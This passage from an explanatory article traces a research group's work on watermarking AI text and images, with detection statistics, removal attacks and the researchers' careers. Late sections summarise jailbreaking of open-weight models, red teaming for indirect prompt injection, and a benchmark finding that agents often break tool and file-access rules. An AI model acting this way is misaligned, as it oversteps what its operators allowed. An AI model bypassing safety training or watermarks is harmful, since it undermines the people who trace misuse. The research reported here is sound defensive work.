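Each token contributes 1 on average in unmarked text. If no run of $m$ tokens repeats and the pseudo-random numbers are ideal, the total follows a known distribution exactly, so the owner can set any false positive rate. For 200 scored tokens and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 234. Predictable text is hard to mark with this method too, because in marked text a position with ten equally likely tokens contributes 2.9 on average, but one with two tokens and a gap of 3 contributes only 1.1.

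The main tests used Llama-2-7B to continue web text from the C4 collection and to answer questions from Alpaca. They again measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Method (temperature 1) | Perplexity, C4 | Detected, C4 | Perplexity, Alpaca | Detected, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, unmarked | 12.5 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Permute-and-flip, unmarked | 8.9 | – | 1.65 | – |
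| KGW | 16.6 | 99.1% | 2.20 | 59.6% |
| Gumbel watermark | 11.4 | 98.8% | 1.70 | 85.8% |
| Permute-and-flip watermark | 8.3 | 98.4% | 1.69 | 81.0% |

Permute-and-flip has a clear gain on web text, but on Alpaca the Gumbel watermark had about the same perplexity and was easier to detect. Lowering the temperature also reduces perplexity. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.8 had a perplexity of 4.2 on C4, well below that of permute-and-flip at 1.0, though with less logit stability. Zhao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by varying the temperature for every method, and they report that permute-and-flip had the best balance of perplexity and detection. Their two-token calculation suggests that its advantage over the Gumbel watermark is slight. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) introduces a new detector for the Gumbel watermark and proves that the combination is nearly optimal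 among schemes that need no access to the model for detection. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the next-token distributions are drawn independently from one source.

Neither scheme withstands edits as well as a fixed green list. In a test where all the watermarks used the four preceding tokens as context, the permute-and-flip detector caught 37.4% of texts paraphrased by DIPPER, the Gumbel detector 36.7% and KGW 5.7%. The four-token context put KGW at a disadvantage compared with its usual one. When 30% of the words were deleted instead, the permute-and-flip and Gumbel detectors still caught about 94% of texts.

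### Finding marked passages in a longer document

These detectors score a whole text, so they can miss a marked paragraph in a long human-written report. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, and Chenwen Liao of Zhejiang University shared first authorship with Zhao.

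Their first method divides the document into blocks of 32 tokens, then of 64, 128 and so on, and tests every block. Any long enough marked passage wholly contains a block at least a quarter of its length, so at least one block has no unmarked text to dilute the signal. But a document of 3,200 tokens has almost 200 blocks, and at a false positive rate of 1% per block, an unmarked document of that length would produce about two false alarms on average. Each block therefore needs a much stricter threshold.

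The second method locates the passage. It treats each token's score as a noisy measurement and estimates the underlying average, which should be higher where the text is marked. This is the curve-recovery problem from Zhao's first paper with Wang, and the method reuses that paper's algorithm. On long documents, the method is much faster than several earlier ones, which took about $n^2$ steps. To avoid errors at the edges, it joins the end of the text to its beginning, starts from several random points and averages the results.

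The team tested both methods with KGW, Unigram and Gumbel watermarks. The average overlap between predicted and true passages (their intersection divided by their union) was above 0.55. Two passages of equal length have an overlap of 0.55 when they share about 71% of their tokens. That is accurate enough for an editor to choose which paragraphs to examine, but not to determine who wrote a given sentence.

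### Independent comparisons

KGW and Unigram-Watermark are still common baselines. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), for instance, compares a faster way of making green lists with KGW on Qwen3-8B. Other researchers' tests of Unigram-Watermark show that it resists removal well, but their results on false positives are much less reassuring.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) tested the watermark at milder strengths on three newer models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 93.1% of marked texts with $\delta = 1.5$, 81.6% with $\delta = 1$ and 53.6% with $\delta = 0.5$. A milder setting may be necessary, because perplexity does not measure all the harm a watermark does. *WaterSearch* (2025) cites studies that found watermarking reduced performance on reasoning, short texts and other tasks with little freedom of wording.

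*MarkSec* (2026) compared removal attacks and found that Unigram-Watermark held up better on a Qwen model than KGW or SynthID-Text. Depending on the condition, attacks succeeded 35% to 83% of the time against Unigram, 68% to 99% against KGW and 87% to 100% against SynthID-Text. The ranking agrees with the 2023 theory, but the strongest attacks still usually worked against Unigram.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the most serious problem. On 10,000 unmarked samples, Unigram's false positive rate was nominally 1% but varied by orders of magnitude from one key to another. This is probably because each key makes common words such as "the" and "of" either green in every document or red in every document, so a key that makes too many of them green can make ordinary prose look marked. The original guarantee still holds, since it averages over keys, but an owner would have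 to test a key on a large body of human writing before using it. In *AutoMark* (2026), where AI agents search for better watermarks, the grader allows for this variation by testing each design with five keys and keeping the worst result.

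## The limits of safeguards, and the work since 2024

### A class of image watermarks that cannot last

The three also attacked watermarks, and their clearest negative result concerns images. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can remove a class of image watermarks without knowing how they work or having access to the detector. The class contains every watermark, including those not yet invented, that changes an image's pixels by at most a fixed amount $\Delta$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Invisible watermarks usually meet this condition, because large changes to the pixels tend to be visible.

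It does so by setting a floor under the detector's errors. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the false positive rate and $\epsilon_2$ the share of marked images that the detector misses after the attack. For every possible detector,

$$\epsilon_2 \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1) - \mu\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The number $\mu$ rises with $\Delta$ and falls as the attack becomes stronger. The detector's task is then as hard as looking at a single number and deciding which of two bell curves, with centres $\mu$ apart, it came from. In one of the paper's illustrations $\mu$ is about 0.86, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked images would miss at least 93% of the marked ones. Pure guessing at the same false positive rate would miss 99%.

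The proof uses a branch of differential privacy in which the same curve limits how well anyone can tell two datasets apart. The group had used tools from that field in its work on Unigram-Watermark to show that a mark barely changes a model's choice of words, and this proof shows that nobody can find the mark afterwards.

Under a second theorem, the attacked picture stays close to the original if the attacker's generative model performs well on unmarked pictures. Researchers can rarely prove that modern image generators meet this condition, so in practice the claim about quality depends on experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested four watermarks on 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images. They removed three of the marks more than 99% of the time. Removing the fourth, StegaStamp, required a much stronger attack, which damaged the pictures more. StegaStamp also changes images far more than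 the others and leaves noticeable blur, so its resistance fits the theoretical result that marks which are harder to remove are also easier to see.

This is why Zhao and colleagues recommend marks tied to an image's meaning. Such a mark may change many pixels as long as the picture still looks similar and shows similar things, so the limit $\Delta$ no longer applies. Their example, a watermark called Tree-Ring, withstood the attacks, though they admit it is imperfect because the mark becomes somewhat visible. A mark is also not safe just because the theorem doesn't cover it. The evidence for Tree-Ring comes from tests against these attacks, and other attackers may do better.

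The three then helped to organise a public test of image watermarks at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ding, Rabbani and colleagues announced the competition in *Erasing the Invisible*. It ran from 18 July to 31 October 2024 and had two tracks, which gave attackers different amounts of knowledge about the watermarks. Ding and colleagues (2025) report 2,722 submissions from 298 teams in *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of images while keeping image quality high. These teams were the best of many specialists and had real-time feedback on their attempts, which an ordinary forger would not get, but an ordinary forger could use a skilled team's tool if the team shared it.

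### When the model carries no mark

In *Watermarking GenAI (Part 3) and Beyond*, his last watermarking lecture of the autumn at UC San Diego, Wang (2025) presented another author's objection to watermarking. A detector recognises only text from watermarked models, so an attacker who has an open-source alternative can use that instead of removing a watermark. The author concludes that watermarks cannot identify AI-generated text in general and do little against misinformation. In his slides, Wang credits the author with concrete reasons but does not endorse the conclusion.

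The objection is right about AI text in general. It matters less for someone who only wants to trace their own property, and Wang goes on to list four other uses of watermarking:

- Owners can mark a model to expose copies made by distillation, for which he cites the Ginsew paper.
- Developers of open-source models can try to add marks that remain detectable after further training.
- Owners of training data can mark the data so that a model trained on it retains a trace.
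- Publishers can mark content that people made. This mark should be fragile, so that it reveals tampering.

A company worried about copying needs to mark only its own model, whatever other developers do. The second use would address the objection most directly, but it is hard because anyone who downloads an open model can change it.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a problem for other safeguards too. In "Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking for Large Language Models" (2024), joint first authors Zhao and Xianjun Yang, with Li, Wang and three others, found that attackers can bypass these models' safety training with little computation.

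### San Diego, Pittsburgh and Berkeley

All three had left Santa Barbara by the late summer of 2024. Li went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and Wang to UC San Diego. *Yu-Xiang Wang's Homepage* lists his years at Santa Barbara as 2018 to 2023, but its news entry about the transfer is from March 2024. Both dates may be right, because he taught his last Santa Barbara course in the autumn of 2023.

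Zhao finished his doctorate in June 2024 and was at UC Berkeley by 11 August, when the page for a joint tutorial listed him there. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he became a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song, who had sat on his dissertation committee. A paper from May 2026 still lists him at Berkeley.

Zhao, Wang and Li gave the August tutorial, *Watermarking for Large Language Model* (2024), at ACL, the main conference on language processing. It lasted three and a half hours and covered the history of text watermarks, current techniques and their difficulties, and marking models to protect copyright. Zhao and colleagues gave a tutorial with the same description at NeurIPS that December.

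New joint research had almost stopped by then. Several older papers reached conferences in 2025, including those on permute-and-flip, marked passages and jailbreaking. But the last new paper by all three in DBLP's list, which runs to January 2026, is the watermarking survey of November 2024, which Song also co-wrote. The one later addition is the competition report, which appears in ML Anthology's *Zhao, Xuandong* with 19 authors. DBLP lists 21 preprints by Zhao for 2025. Song co-wrote 17 of them, Li one and Wang none.

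### Zhao's plans and his work at Berkeley

In the last chapter of his dissertation, Zhao set out three directions for his future research. The first was to watermark text, images and sound together, using one secret function to control the marks in all of them, so that a faint signal in a caption could reinforce one in the picture beside it. He also hoped to monitor misuse, such as cheating in schools.

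The closest result is "An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models", which Sam Gunn, Zhao and Song published at ICLR in 2025. In cryptography, "undetectable" means that nobody without the key can tell marked output from unmarked output in a reasonable amount of computing time, even with many samples to compare.

This requirement is stronger than the one the Gumbel watermark meets, as an exercise in Wang's course showed. Students used the watermark to generate DNA sequences. With a fixed key, one correct program had only four possible outputs and another sometimes produced just one, a repetition anyone would notice.

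Wang then explained how Miranda Christ, Gunn and Or Zamir had avoided this for text. Their scheme starts marking only after the model has made enough random choices that the secret function almost never receives the same input twice. Cropping or editing the text can easily break the mark. Christ and Gunn later used a special error-correcting code to make an undetectable mark that also survives edits.

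Gunn, Zhao and Song's main result is an undetectable watermarking scheme for image generators. Undetectability means that no practical test without the key could measure a loss of image quality from the watermark. It is separate from resistance to removal, and a scheme may have only one of these properties. The paper covers only part of Zhao's plan because it watermarks only images. No later title in DBLP's list suggests a watermark shared between text and images.

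Zhao has followed his second plan much more closely. He expected future models to have access to databases, operating systems and even robots, and he proposed automatic red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Some of his 2025 papers present a tool that searches for weaknesses to indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) and a defence against it. Others assess the safety of the reasoning model R1 and propose better safety training.

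The most recent example is *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, May 2026). Zhao is one of its eleven authors, seven of whom are at Santa Barbara. They studied the harness, the software around an AI agent that gives it tools and passes messages between agents. They were concerned that an agent may give a correct and harmless answer after opening a file it had no permission to read. Most earlier benchmarks would count such a run as a success because they scored only the answer or the final state of the system.

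Their benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, among them finance, healthcare and software engineering. The users' requests are all harmless, so the risk comes from the agents' own decisions. On average a task has 55 rules about which agent may use which tool, and about half of the rules forbid a tool. Hidden logs record every tool call, file access and message, which means that the auditors need not rely on what the agents report. The overall score for a task is

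$$S \times (0.7\,C + 0.15\,A + 0.15\,P),$$

where $S$ measures how well the agents kept to the rules, $C$ how much of the task they completed, $A$ how sound their individual actions were, and $P$ how well they coped with disturbances such as planted instructions or broken tools. All four run from 0 to 1. A run that is perfect except for an $S$ of 0.6 scores 0.6. One that breaks no rules but completes only half the task can score 0.65. The weights are the researchers' choice, and different ones could change the ranking of systems.

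Liu and colleagues tested ten configurations and found that agents often completed tasks unsafely. Most violations involved access to files and other resources, or information that one agent passed to another. Using several agents widened the range of risks. Violations also accumulated over longer runs, which is partly to be expected, since each extra step is another chance to break a rule.

Zhao has published less on his third plan, privacy and policy. He co-wrote a paper on red teaming for privacy leaks in December 2024 and a survey of memorisation in language models in July 2025. Memorisation was also the subject of his first paper with both Wang and Li. He had intended to bring differential privacy and federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners) into every stage of model development, but none of his titles since the dissertation mentions either. His closest work to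 policy is a position paper from October 2025, which argues that watermarking will need to suit the interests of those who have to adopt it.

Some of Zhao's work at Berkeley wasn't in any of the plans. "Learning to Reason without External Rewards" (2025), for example, is about training models to reason, which has more to do with capability than safety.

### How far the partnership changed Wang's agenda

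Zhao's turn towards AI safety is clear from his publications. Wang's is harder to judge because he was already an established researcher working on several subjects before the partnership began, and he continued with most of them.

In early 2026 Wang listed watermarking generative AI first among four recent interests on his homepage. The others were practical differential privacy, reinforcement learning and the theory of deep learning. He also wrote that his laboratory aims in part to solve societal problems that emerge with AI, such as protecting data privacy and preventing abuse.

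In the autumn of 2024, Wang taught DSC 291 at UC San Diego as a class on differential privacy. A year later, he taught it as a course on AI safety. The schedule in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) lists 16 lectures, including three on watermarking and others on poisoned training data, AI-text detectors, and jailbreaking and prompt injection. One session covered existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. It included a student presentation on the "doomers" and "boomers" of AI and a discussion of what the class thought now that they knew how the technology worked.

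Wang's watermarking lectures draw directly on his work with Zhao and Li, and his slides cite Unigram-Watermark, permute-and-flip, Ginsew and the image-watermark paper. He would probably have taught that part of the course differently without them. The other lectures are weaker evidence of the partnership's influence, because a course on the safety of generative AI would normally include jailbreaking and data poisoning.

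Wang's earlier work also explains part of the change. He was teaching differential privacy at Santa Barbara in 2021, before the three had published together, and he holds a National Science Foundation grant for research on it. Privacy research already aims to protect people from the misuse of data, and it supplied much of the mathematics for the watermarks, so it alone could have led him to work on generative AI.

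ChatGPT may well be another reason watermarking later became so prominent on Wang's homepage and in his teaching. It made the misuse of language models a common concern, and by 2025 a data science department had good reason to offer a course on the subject whether or not one of its professors had worked on watermarks. ChatGPT was released too late to explain how the joint work began.

Wang's group has continued to publish mostly on subjects other than AI safety, which is the strongest evidence against a general turn to that field. Of the five papers Wang announced at ICML in 2025, one was on language-model safety, and the others were on private learning, curve fitting, changing data and a way of making neural networks sparser. NeurIPS singled out two of the group's papers that year, on the theory of neural networks and on differential privacy. The two papers he announced for ICLR in 2026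 were on faster text generation and on why trained networks perform well on new data. None of the four research projects he features on his homepage is about watermarking.

The partnership therefore seems to have given Wang a new subject and a reason to teach AI safety, while most of his group's research continued as before. His NeurIPS tutorials covered both kinds of work. In December 2024 he taught one on watermarking with Li and Zhao, and a year later he taught another with two other colleagues on why training deep networks becomes unstable.
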